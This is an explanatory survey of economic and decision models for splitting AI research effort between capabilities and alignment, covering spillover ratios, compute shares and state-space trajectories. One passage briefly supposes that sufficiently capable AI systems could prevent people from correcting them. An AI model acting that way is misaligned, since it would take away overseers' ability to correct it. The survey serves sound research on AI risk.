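# Models of how to divide AI research between capabilities and alignment

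## The decision these models address, and how effort is divided now

Capability research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Alignment research aims to make those systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of safety research, which also includes work such as preventing people from misusing AI systems. Since 2015, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built models of how to divide effort between capability and alignment research, and of how progress in one affects the other. Many of these models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the intellectual tasks a human can. An unaligned AGI would pursue something other than what its makers intended, and might be so capable that nobody could stop it.

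The choice between capabilities and alignment research comes up at very different scales. A doctoral student, for example, may have to pick between a project on working out what a neural network has learned and one on making training more stable. The first looks like alignment work, but engineers could also use its tools to find out why a model underperforms and build a stronger one.

A research group faces a different version of this decision when it finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably and has to decide whether to publish. Publishing would help everyone who works on alignment, and also every company that wants a more useful product.

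AI laboratories also have to split their chips among training stronger models, making them safer and serving customers, and regulators may want to influence that split. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI writes that the AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute (computing power) and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers buy much of this capacity years ahead, so in the short run they are mostly dividing chips they already have.

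### Why the label on a project does not settle the matter

An aligned AGI requires both a system capable enough to count as AGI and the knowledge of how to align it, while an unaligned AGI requires only the capability. Capability research therefore brings both outcomes nearer, whereas pure alignment research brings only the aligned one nearer. However, a good deal of alignment research isn't pure, because it also produces capability progress as a by-product, known as capability spillover.

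A little notation makes the trade-off exact. Let $P$ be the probability that the arrival of AGI goes well, $A$ the stock of alignment knowledge and $C$ the stock of capability knowledge. A project that adds one unit to $A$ and spills $k$ units into $C$ changes $P$ by roughly

$$\Delta P \approx \frac{\partial P}{\partial A} + k\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial C}.$$

The first term is positive. The second is negative if extra capability without extra alignment knowledge brings a dangerous system closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of alignment knowledge raises $P$ by 0.003 and a unit of capability lowers it by 0.001. A project with $k=2$ then slightly raises $P$ and a project with $k=4$ slightly lowers it, though both might count as alignment research.

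Nobody can observe these derivatives directly, so researchers infer them from models, using assumptions about how much work of each kind remains, who is likely to finish first and what happens if they finish unprepared. Intuition is unreliable even about the sign. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, proves that moving compute from capability research to safety research can raise the risk of catastrophe. This happens in his model when the safety work yields no knowledge, because the laboratory then advances more slowly and spends more months running models at each dangerous level of capability, with no better protection than before. Gan treats this as a failure case, and his central scenario assumes that safety research is quite productive. Still, whether more safety research reduces risk depends on assumptions, and one purpose of a model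 is to make them explicit.

### Direction and speed

Much of this literature builds on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could more easily change the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the hazards of the others. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, it means promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it means putting defences in place before many independent powers have the means to attack. He thought work that advances offence and defence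 equally was roughly neutral for security.

Bostrom returned to the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and most arguments for funding alignment research ahead of capability research now rest on some version of it. The principle differs from a call to slow down, because halving the pace of all AI research, alignment included, would delay every discovery without changing their order. A general slowdown could still matter if outside institutions use the extra time, but that is a separate argument. Gan similarly distinguishes models that represent technology with a single variable, which can only be used to choose how fast it advances, from his own, in which a regulator chooses a direction by moving compute between safety and capability.

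The principle relies on two weak assumptions. The first is that someone can tell in advance which research will protect people and which will endanger them, but in AI the same technique can do both. The second is that advancing one technology leaves the others roughly where they were, which is false when progress in one spills over into another.

### The average split and the next unit of effort

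The doctoral student, the research group and the laboratory all need to know what one more unit of effort would achieve in each area, which economists call the marginal effect. A finding that 6 percent of a laboratory's research effort goes to safety would be an average, which describes where effort has gone rather than what more of it would achieve.

The gap between the two can be wide, and an assumption in Gan's model gives a sense of it. His laboratory starts with 5 percent of its compute in safety research. Half of its safety learning would happen without any dedicated compute, for instance because staff study the models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute it gets. Write $s$ for the safety share and $y$ for the rate of learning, set to 1 at the start:

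$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}.$$

Doubling the share to 10 percent raises $y$ from 1 to about 1.21. Crediting all the original learning to the original five percentage points would give a yield of 0.2 per point, whereas the next five points yield about 0.04 each. These numbers are Gan's assumptions, not measurements, but any activity with diminishing returns follows the same pattern.

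Diminishing returns support the common argument that, because so few people work on alignment, easy discoveries remain and additional work would have a large effect. The argument fails where something other than effort is scarce, such as good research ideas, experienced supervisors or access to the strongest models. It also fails if the next project on the list has a high $k$.

Laboratories sometimes reason at the margin in public. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a running list of safety goals, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had delayed the first phase of an ambitious security research programme from May to September. It moved the people and resources to ordinary hardening of its systems because it judged the safety benefits there to be greater. In October it reported on a process that checked a sample of its training data against the principles it wants its models to follow. The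 process had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, though data review as a whole may be very valuable.

### People and papers

The share of effort that goes to safety depends a great deal on what one counts.

A group of senior researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Science* in 2024 that an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated about 2 percent for 2017 to 2022. Both figures predate most of the field's recent growth. Counting papers also gives a workshop note the same weight as a landmark result and leaves out research that companies don't publish. Companies probably withhold a larger share of their capability research, since trade secrets are worth more there, so safety's share of all research results may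 be lower than these estimates.

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. His 2022 figure for technical work was about 300. The number of capabilities researchers is much less certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed in 2023 that the world had 100,000 machine learning researchers and about 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of more than 300 to 1. He defined alignment narrowly and capabilities research very broadly, since most of the 100,000 have nothing to do with AGI. Comparing only the staff of the leading laboratories would give safety a far larger share.

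Headcounts are also becoming a less useful measure of effort. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led about 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If AI agents do more of the research, the division of effort between capabilities and alignment will depend more on how many chips each has and less on how many people.

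### Compute and money

The best-known figure for compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Research and development driven by AI itself took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the same document, Anthropic proposed that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes.

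This share covers only one company's research compute in one week, and excludes the chips that serve customers. Gan notes that the labels behind it were a best effort. It probably understates safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, a caveat that IT之家 attributes to Anthropic.

The split between research and customers comes from a different document, the registration statement (Form S-1) that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. Gan calculates from the financial statements in it that at most 38 percent of compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The table lists the remainders alongside estimates by Epoch AI that Gan cites.

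| Developer and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three quarters | research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60 percent | research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62 percent | everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73 percent | everything except paying customers |

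These shares all measure dollars and include some safety work, so none is a share for capability research alone. The two bounds from the registration statement also include free users and the company's internal use of its own models, so the true research share could be well below 73 percent. The shares change quickly, as the two rows for OpenAI show.

The two Anthropic documents together allow a rough estimate of the company's spending on safety compute. If research took 73 percent of compute and safety took 6 percent of that, safety got a little over 4 percent of the total. At nearly $10 billion a quarter, this comes to somewhat more than $400 million a quarter, about what the company spent on all its compute in 2023. The estimate relies on one week's labels and assumes that a chip-hour costs the same whatever it is used for, so it is good only to an order of magnitude. When total spending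 quadruples every year, a constant share gives safety four times the compute each year, though capability research grows just as fast.

A share of compute is also different from a share of the budget. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory spends 80 percent of its research money on compute and 20 percent on staff. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute and employs 25 percent of the staff, it receives 9.8 percent of the money (4.8 percent as compute and 5 percent as staff). Safety's share of the laboratory's research is then 6 percent measured by compute, about 10 percent by spending, and 25 percent by staff.

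Better accounts would need records that laboratories do not yet keep. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it assesses as a whole rather than by workload. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job's chip-hours, type, user and model, then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else and publish the totals. They concede that a company under pressure could game the basic version, but argue that tougher auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 points of total compute, the error is small enough to check whether capability research takes 66 percent or 20 percent, the two cases in their made-up example, but too large to check a safety share the size of Anthropic's.

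A frontier laboratory also does not represent AI work worldwide. Most AI compute is probably used outside frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI*. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic's considerably fewer. Much capability progress also comes from universities, chip designers and smaller companies, and nobody has measured their division of effort in this way.

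### Two proposed shares: a fifth and a third

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that month to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

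The pledge also covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, a fixed amount that would not grow with its later compute. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, spending would grow 27-fold in three years, so OpenAI could have kept its pledge while the share for alignment fell from 20 percent in 2023 to less than 1 percent in 2026.

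Bengio and his co-authors made a larger demand in a 2024 article in *Science*, calling on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That amount would grow with the budget, which avoids the flaw in OpenAI's wording. The target covers all spending, including salaries, and "ethical use" includes far more than alignment. We therefore can't tell from Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute how far the company is from the target, although it would take a very labour-intensive safety programme to close a gap that wide.

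The one-third proposal also concerns only the average. It does not specify which projects should get the money, and a laboratory could reach a third by relabelling existing work or by funding alignment projects with heavy spillover. Gan and others have since studied minimum shares that a regulator would enforce, but the main American agreement so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not include one. The six AI and chip companies that signed it in September 2026 committed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

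## Ratio models: how much capability progress may an alignment project release?

To choose between alignment projects, a funder needs to know how much capability spillover is too much. Ozzie Gooen and Justin Shovelain tried to work this out in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI.) They posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where readers' comments exposed several of its weak points.

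The paper contains two models. One is a test for a single research project, and the other gives a yearly target for an organisation that wants to make sure aligned AGI arrives before unaligned AGI.

### A test for a single project

Let $G$ be the amount of research the world still has to do before someone can build an AGI of any sort, and $F$ the amount it still has to do before someone can build an aligned one. Gooen and Shovelain don't define the units precisely, but they treat a unit of alignment research as comparable with a unit of capability research. They make three assumptions:

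1. Some fixed amount $G$ of further research is enough to produce an unaligned AGI.
2. Some fixed amount $F$ of further research is enough to produce an aligned AGI.
3. If the world completes $G$ first, it gets an unaligned AGI, and if it completes $F$ first, it gets an aligned one.

The friendliness ratio compares the two amounts:

$$f = \frac{F}{G}.$$

Gooen and Shovelain took $f$ to be well above 1, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2007 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

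Now suppose a project contributes $F_p$ units of alignment research and $G_p$ units of capability research. Its leakage ratio is $G_p/F_p$, the same quantity as the spillover $k$ in the formula for $\Delta P$ earlier. The project passes the test if

$$\frac{F_p}{G_p} > f, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{G_p}{F_p} < \frac{1}{f}.$$

This follows from what remains once the project is over. The world then has $F-F_p$ units of alignment research and $G-G_p$ units of capability research to go, and a little algebra shows that

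$$\frac{F-F_p}{G-G_p} < \frac{F}{G} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{F_p}{G_p} > \frac{F}{G}.$$

A project that passes therefore lowers the friendliness ratio for later projects, while one that fails raises it and requires later research to compensate.

In the paper's main example, $G$ is 200 and $F$ is 2,000, so $f$ is 10 and the highest acceptable leakage ratio is 0.1. An organisation is choosing among three imaginary projects.

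| Project | Alignment units per capability unit | Leakage ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a rat | 6 | 0.17 | fails |
| Mathematics paper | 11 | 0.09 | passes |
| Technical advocacy for aligned AI | 14 | 0.07 | passes |

The rat simulation fails even though it yields six times as much alignment research as capability research. Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. If $f$ is 10, this defence is very weak, because the project would have to advance alignment more than ten times as much. Gooen and Shovelain also give a harsher case, in which 2,000 units of alignment research remain but only 20 of capability research. Publishing 20 units of alignment research and one of capability research would then make the problem worse, because it would complete 1 percent of the remaining alignment work and 5 percent of the remaining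 capability work.

The bar drops quickly if less alignment work remains. With $F$ at 100 and $G$ at 200, $f$ would be 0.5, and a project could release almost two units of capability research for each unit of alignment research and still pass. Researchers now disagree about how much alignment work remains. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer's own view is that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's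 optimism would approve many projects that the 2015 paper would rule out, but would also see less reason to do them.

### A yearly target for an organisation

The paper's other model concerns an alignment venture, meaning a group (or a set of cooperating groups) that takes responsibility for getting to aligned AGI first. Write $F'_i$ and $G'_i$ for the alignment and capability research that the venture adds each year, with $i$ for internal. Write $F'_e$ and $G'_e$ for what the rest of the world adds, with $e$ for external. Gooen and Shovelain add two assumptions here, that all four rates stay fairly constant and that the venture's work doesn't change what outsiders do. The years until each kind of research is complete are then

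$$t_F = \frac{F}{F'_i + F'_e}, \qquad t_G = \frac{G}{G'_i + G'_e}.$$

The venture succeeds if $t_F < t_G$. Multiplying both sides by the two denominators and dividing by $G$ gives

$$F'_i + F'_e > f\,(G'_i + G'_e),$$

and moving the external alignment research to the right gives the venture's target:

$$F'_i > f\,G'_i + \left(f\,G'_e - F'_e\right).$$

The bracketed term is the rest of the world's shortfall, which the venture would have to make up even if it released no capability research. Each unit of capability research it releases adds $f$ units to the amount it must produce.

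With $F=2{,}000$ and $G=200$ as before, suppose for illustration that the rest of the world does 10 units of alignment research and 20 units of capability research a year. Without the venture, the world would reach AGI in 10 years but take 200 years to learn to align it. The bracket comes to 190, so the venture has to do more than 19 times as much alignment research as the rest of the world, and even more than that to release any capability research.

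| Venture's alignment research per year | Capability research it must stay below per year | Leakage ratio it must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5 | 0.021 |
| 390 | 20 | 0.051 |
| 1,190 | 100 | 0.084 |

At every speed, the venture's average leakage has to stay below 0.1, the limit for a single project. The mathematics paper from the earlier example passes the project test with a leakage ratio of 0.09. But a venture that produced only such papers would need more than 1,900 units of alignment research a year to win, which is nearly all the alignment work there is to do. A project that passes the test improves the world's position, but the world may still be on course to lose.

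Delay tightens both limits. If the venture starts five years late, the world will have completed 50 units of alignment research and 100 of capability research. That leaves 1,950 units of alignment research and 100 of capability research, so $f$ nearly doubles to 19.5. The minimum output of a venture that leaks nothing doubles from 190 to 380 units a year. The highest acceptable leakage ratio for a single project falls to about 0.05, and all three projects in the table now exceed it.

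Gooen and Shovelain found their numbers "a bit depressing", because the world does so much AI research that they could hardly imagine it doing alignment research even faster. The publication counts from the previous section support this. If every paper counted as one unit and 2 percent of AI papers were about safety, the world would be on course to win only if $f$ were below about 0.02. Most AI papers bring AGI no closer, so the true ratio is probably much less lopsided, but only an enormous correction would make up for an $f$ of 10.

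They did see some ways for a project to pass. Diminishing returns may make a unit of alignment research easier to produce than a unit of capability research. And $G'_i$ counts only research that reaches whoever ends up building AGI, so alignment groups can share risky results with each other as long as the results don't leak. For example, a hypothetical project with 30 units of alignment research and 6 of capability research has a ratio of 5 if it is published openly, and fails. If it is circulated privately, fewer alignment researchers will see it, so its alignment value might fall to 24 units. But if only 2 units of capability research leak, the ratio rises to 12 and the project passes. The model can guide decisions about what to publish as well as what to work on.

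### Where the test and the calendar disagree

The project test can also reject a project that looks worthwhile on other grounds. In the same illustrative world, with no venture, a project that delivers 50 units of alignment research and 10 units of capability research all at once has a ratio of 5, so it fails. It leaves 1,950 units of alignment research and 190 units of capability research to be done, which brings AGI forward from 10 years away to 9.5. Finishing the alignment work by then would take about 205 units a year, up from 200 without the project.

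At the world's actual pace, however, the project saves five years of alignment research and half a year of capability research. Alignment now takes 195 years and AGI 9.5, so the gap between the two dates has narrowed from 190 years to 185.5. With $F'$ and $G'$ as the world's total yearly rates, a project narrows the gap whenever

$$\frac{F_p}{G_p} > \frac{F'}{G'}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.5. The same project's ratio is half the threshold set by the ratio of remaining work, but ten times the threshold set by the ratio of current rates.

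Which bar is appropriate depends on what one is uncertain about. A commenter on the paper complained that its inputs ought to be probability distributions, and Gooen and Shovelain had themselves listed uncertainty among the improvements still to make. Putting it in resolves the conflict. After the project, aligned AGI comes first if

$$\frac{F-F_p}{F'} < \frac{G-G_p}{G'}.$$

Suppose the remaining amounts are known and the future rates are not. The condition rearranges to

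$$\frac{F'}{G'} > \frac{F-F_p}{G-G_p},$$

and the project raises the chance of success only if it lowers the right-hand side, which is the 2015 test. For example, let capability research run at 20 units a year and let the rate of alignment research be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 400. Before the project, success requires a rate above 200, which has a probability of 50 percent. Afterwards it requires about 205, and the probability drops to 48.7 percent.

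Now suppose the rates are known and the remaining amounts are not. The condition becomes

$$\frac{F}{F'} - \frac{G}{G'} < \frac{F_p}{F'} - \frac{G_p}{G'}.$$

Only the right-hand side depends on the project, and the project helps whenever that side is positive, so the gap between the dates is the correct guide. Suppose the rates are 10 and 20, $G$ is 200, and nobody knows how hard alignment is, with $F$ equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 200. The world wins if $F$ is below 100 without the project or below 145 with it, so the project raises the probability of winning from 50 percent to 72.5 percent.

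The bars coincide when the race is level, because $F/F' = G/G'$ is equivalent to $F/G = F'/G'$. A project of ordinary size can change the outcome only if the finish would have been close without it, so when both the rates and the amounts are uncertain, the bar to use is the ratio in those close futures. In the illustrative world, the finish could be close because alignment needs far less research than expected, in which case a project can leak a fair amount of capability progress and still be acceptable. It could also be close because alignment research speeds up twentyfold, in which case leakage is very harmful. Someone counting on a surge in alignment research should therefore be stricter about leakage than someone who hopes alignment will turn out to be easy.

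The gap is also the number of years a pause in capability research would have to last if alignment work continued at its old pace.

### What the two thresholds leave out

An early commenter, jessicat, instead saw the purpose of alignment research as turning the alignment problem into a capability problem. Someone might, for instance, find a procedure that yields an aligned AGI when given a good enough reinforcement learning system (one that learns by trial and error from rewards). Every later advance in reinforcement learning would then also be progress towards aligned AGI. The authors replied that $F$ would be the research needed to find such a procedure, plus any extra capabilities it required. If $F$ turned out to be small, an alignment venture would have an easy time and could stop worrying about leakage.

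In response, jessicat split the problem into two stages. Finding the procedure would probably leak little and take less research than building an AGI, but the procedure might then need more advanced capabilities than an unaligned AGI does. Suppose an unaligned AGI needs 100 more units of capability research and an aligned one needs 120 units of the same research. Every unit then counts equally towards both, so every project has a ratio of 1 when the required ratio is 1.2. Whichever projects are chosen, an unaligned AGI becomes possible 20 units before an aligned one. In jessicat's view, developers would have to do the last stretch in secret and avoid leaving the capabilities lying around for long. The authors replied gloomily that these would be the most dangerous secrets of all time, and they doubted that anyone could keep them for more than about 20 years.

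The assumption that the first threshold crossed determines the outcome is even more doubtful. In the comments, the authors called it the most controversial in the paper and hoped it was false. They conceded that the model isn't very useful if people have a long time to work with an AGI as it develops. Another commenter defended a weaker version, arguing that the assumption is close enough to true if an AI becomes dangerous within the weeks, months or years that people would need to check its motives, even if it doesn't do so within moments of its creation.

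Events since 2015 count against the strongest version of this assumption. Developers have trained, tested and corrected a long series of increasingly capable models, and much alignment research consists of experiments on them. Capability progress has therefore given alignment researchers systems to study, and the model has no term for this benefit. The assumption could still hold later if AI systems above some level of capability can prevent people from correcting them. In that case, $G$ should measure the distance to that level, and the arrival of AGI as such would matter less.

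On diminishing returns, jessicat pointed out that if discoveries have to build on each other, doubling the number of researchers won't double the year's progress. The authors replied that their units measure the significance of research, not the effort behind it. That is a fair reply for the project test, where only results matter. It helps less with the venture's target, because estimating the effort needed to produce 190 units a year requires knowing how quickly the returns fall.

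The assumption that inside and outside research don't influence each other also favours leaky projects. If each capability result that the venture releases inspires half as much capability research outside, the true leakage is 1.5 times the apparent one. A project with a measured leakage ratio of 0.08 then has a true ratio of 0.12, which exceeds a limit of 0.1. Published alignment work can also inspire outsiders, which has the opposite effect.

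Other commenters thought the exercise was premature. One compared it to a video game in which players collect research points, and objected that real research depends on particular insights, some of which aligned and unaligned AGI probably share. Another thought the mathematics was merely decorative without estimates of actual leakage. The model can accommodate shared insights, since one result can count towards both $F$ and $G$, but the complaint about estimates is hard to answer. The authors said that they wanted to establish the equations first and that the theory would become much more useful with real numbers.

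Four years later, nobody seemed to have produced those numbers. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a 2019 forum post, said that as far as its author knew, nobody had studied the question thoroughly. The post described something of a consensus that safety researchers in mainstream machine learning needn't worry about their effect on capabilities, because somebody else would probably make the same discovery within six months. The author mostly agreed, having set aside some ambitious capability projects and then seen others carry them out soon afterwards, but suspected that motivated reasoning and groupthink might also explain the consensus.

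In Gooen and Shovelain's model, the six-month argument is weaker than it sounds. If outsiders do 20 units of capability research a year regardless, a rival who no longer has to make the discovery will move on to the next one, and $G$ still falls. The argument is stronger if several groups are about to make the same discovery at once, because publishing it then saves little effort.

Researchers seem to have stayed tolerant of spillover. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a survey in which about 70 percent of respondents disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65 percent disagreed that alignment research and capability progress are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work. A ratio rule is compatible with these views because it permits spillover up to a limit,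 but we can't tell from the answers what limit respondents would accept.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Both bars treat research as a quantity of work that more people can finish sooner, but some research may take a long time however many people work on it. An early form of this argument appears in Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He thought that aligned AI would depend more on mathematics and on insights that build on one another, whereas developers could cobble together unaligned AI from many separate pieces. On this reasoning, as *Economic growth and parallelization of work* explains, alignment research would gain less from many people working in parallel and would fall behind in a fast-growing economy. Unaligned AI would also benefit more from raw computing power. Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth would probably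 improve the chances of aligned AI, because it pushes back the deadline.

Nate Soares of MIRI later turned this into an argument against alignment projects that release capability progress, using a deliberately simple model. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that many people can do at once. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI forward by two years is fatal, because it leaves 24 years for work that takes 25.

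The 2015 test would approve this project by a huge margin. Measure capability research in years at the current pace, so that $G$ is 26 and $F$ is 1,000 person-years. The bar is then about 38 person-years of alignment research for each year of capability research. The project delivers 900 for 2, or 450 to 1, nearly twelve times the bar. To repair the test one would need a further condition. If $S$ is the longest stretch of alignment research that has to happen in sequence, then a project that doesn't shorten $S$ is safe only if

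$$\frac{G-G_p}{G'} > S.$$

In Soares's example the project can afford to cost at most one year, however much parallel work it completes.

Soares expects the real landscape to be more complicated, but he thinks that time is the scarce resource and that most projects defended on the grounds that they advance alignment more than capabilities do more harm than good. He considers the objection that the brightest people will turn to alignment once a dangerous AI is close, so even a few remaining years will contain many researcher-years. He answers that researcher-years can't substitute for the slow process of replacing bad concepts with better ones. He points to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to work on the concepts for years. He makes an exception for some theoretical alignment research that might also advance capabilities,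 partly because it seems to him to be sequential.

The historical examples are suggestive, but both come from theory, and engineering often moves much faster with more resources, as in wartime. How sequential alignment research is depends on whether researchers are still looking for its basic concepts. An answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim that safety research gains less from parallel work. The argument also assumes that capability research is less sequential. If AGI also depends on a long sequence of discoveries, then a project that leaks only parallel capability work hardly brings it closer, and the project in Soares's example might not shorten the time to AGI at all.

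Once AI systems do research, developers can easily add copies to work in parallel, and whichever kind of research depends more on sequential work falls behind. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers three cases for what happens after AI takes over research and development: explosive technological growth if limits on parallel work don't bind, a slower explosion if they bind softly, and none if they bind hard. If capability research ran into such limits, alignment research would have more calendar time. Epoch AI also notes that an AI system's judgement about which research to pursue could improve much faster than a person's. If AI systems could do the conceptual work in alignment ten times as fast as people, 25 years of sequential work would take two and a half, but developers would have to trust AI systems with the part of the work that is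 hardest to check.

### Fuel tanks and the dual-useness ratio

The idea of comparing two kinds of progress has lasted better than the equations. A commenter on *Some background for reasoning about dual use alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post, described a version that came from a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In this version, AI capabilities and AI alignment each have a fuel tank, and many pieces of research add to both in different proportions. If the capabilities tank fills first, humanity loses, so the aim is to choose strategies that fill the alignment tank faster.

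This is the 2015 model without the algebra, and it keeps the assumption that whichever tank fills first determines the outcome. The commenter found it a useful shorthand, although the post's author had moved away from ratios because they summarise a decision without helping anyone reason towards it. The picture also makes it easy to forget that the tanks may differ in size. If the alignment tank holds 2,000 units and the capability tank holds 200, a project that adds five units of alignment for each unit of capability appears to favour alignment, but it fills 0.25 percent of the alignment tank for every 0.5 percent of the capability tank.

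*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, another LessWrong post from 2023, is about people deciding whether to do alignment research inside an AI company. It argues that most practical alignment techniques both bring AGI somewhat closer and improve the chance that things go well, and that treating this as a yes-or-no matter is a mistake. It says people should debate whether a technique improves alignment enough to justify the acceleration it causes, rather than whether the technique belongs to alignment or to capabilities. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train chatbots.

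The post doesn't specify how much is enough. Unlike the 2015 ratio, its ratio compares time lost with probability gained, so anyone using it has to put a value on time. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year before AGI would raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. A technique that brings AGI forward by a month would then have to add more than a twelfth of a percentage point through its alignment benefits. This version avoids having to estimate $F$ or $G$, though the value of a year depends on much the same unknowns.

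According to *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, people who go to work on alignment at a company like OpenAI will by default look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to justify to their acquaintances. Estimation errors make this worse, because a project that appears just good enough may actually fall short, and researchers looking for a reason to go ahead will tend to overestimate its benefits. The post recommends sending people who have many ideas and are willing to drop them, since they can hold out for a much better ratio, while somebody attached to one big idea must accept its ratio.

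## State-space models: the world's distance from good and bad outcomes

A ratio describes a single project, or the state of research at one moment. It can't show how the balance between alignment and capability research might shift over the next decade, or how a decision made now would change what follows. Five years after his paper with Gooen, Shovelain returned to the problem at Convergence Analysis, which began as a research collaboration between him and David Kristoffersson. *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 2020) represents the world as a point moving on a map towards good or bad outcomes.

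### Position and path

In the simplest version of the map, the horizontal coordinate $x$ is the world's distance from an unaligned AGI, and the vertical coordinate $y$ is its distance from an aligned one. The world starts in the upper right. Capability research moves it left, and alignment research moves it down. The world ends up with an unaligned AGI if $x$ falls below zero first, and with an aligned AGI if $y$ does.

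The good and bad outcomes are both absorbing states, meaning that the world never leaves one after reaching it. Kristoffersson and Shovelain define a stably bad future as one in which an existential catastrophe has happened. In a stably good future, society has become wise and coordinated enough to guarantee that no such catastrophe will happen, perhaps with the help of an aligned AGI. Reaching this future takes more than building an aligned AGI, although they treat the two as the same in their main illustration.

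The 2015 model is the special case in which the world moves in a straight line at constant speed:

$$x(t) = G - G't, \qquad y(t) = F - F't.$$

The path drops by $F'/G'$ for each unit it moves left. A line from the starting point to the corner where the axes meet drops by $F/G$, the friendliness ratio, for each unit it moves left. A path steeper than this line reaches aligned AGI first, and a shallower path reaches unaligned AGI first. A project is a jump of $G_p$ to the left and $F_p$ down, and it passes the 2015 test if the jump is steeper than the line to the corner.

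Siebe Rozendal arrived at the same rule in a comment on the post and turned it into a policy for funders. If aligned AGI is 100 units away and unaligned AGI is 10, funders would refuse any project with a ratio below 10, as well as any project with a 1 percent or greater chance of a 10-unit step towards unaligned AGI. Such a step would reach unaligned AGI, so the second condition guards against rare, disastrous leaks that would not show up in an average.

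Another commenter, Adam Shimi, used the map to explain why he wanted to leave distributed computing for AI safety. He pictured the world's motion as an arrow that safety research rotates and better computing lengthens, so that the world reaches the same destination sooner. Kristoffersson agreed that general technological progress should lengthen the arrow without rotating it. But this is true only if progress speeds up capabilities and alignment research in proportion. If unaligned AGI benefits more from raw computing power, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013, better computing also turns the arrow toward bad outcomes.

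### Curved paths and linked axes

Research rates change, so the real path probably bends. Suppose both outcomes are 100 units away and the world does half a unit of alignment research for every unit of capability research. If that ratio held, the world would reach unaligned AGI with 50 units of alignment research still to do, and a funder who looked only at current rates would give up on alignment research. But if better AI systems raise the ratio to two units of alignment research per unit of capability research halfway along, 75 units of alignment research remain, and the world completes them after another 37.5 units of capability research, with 12.5 to spare.

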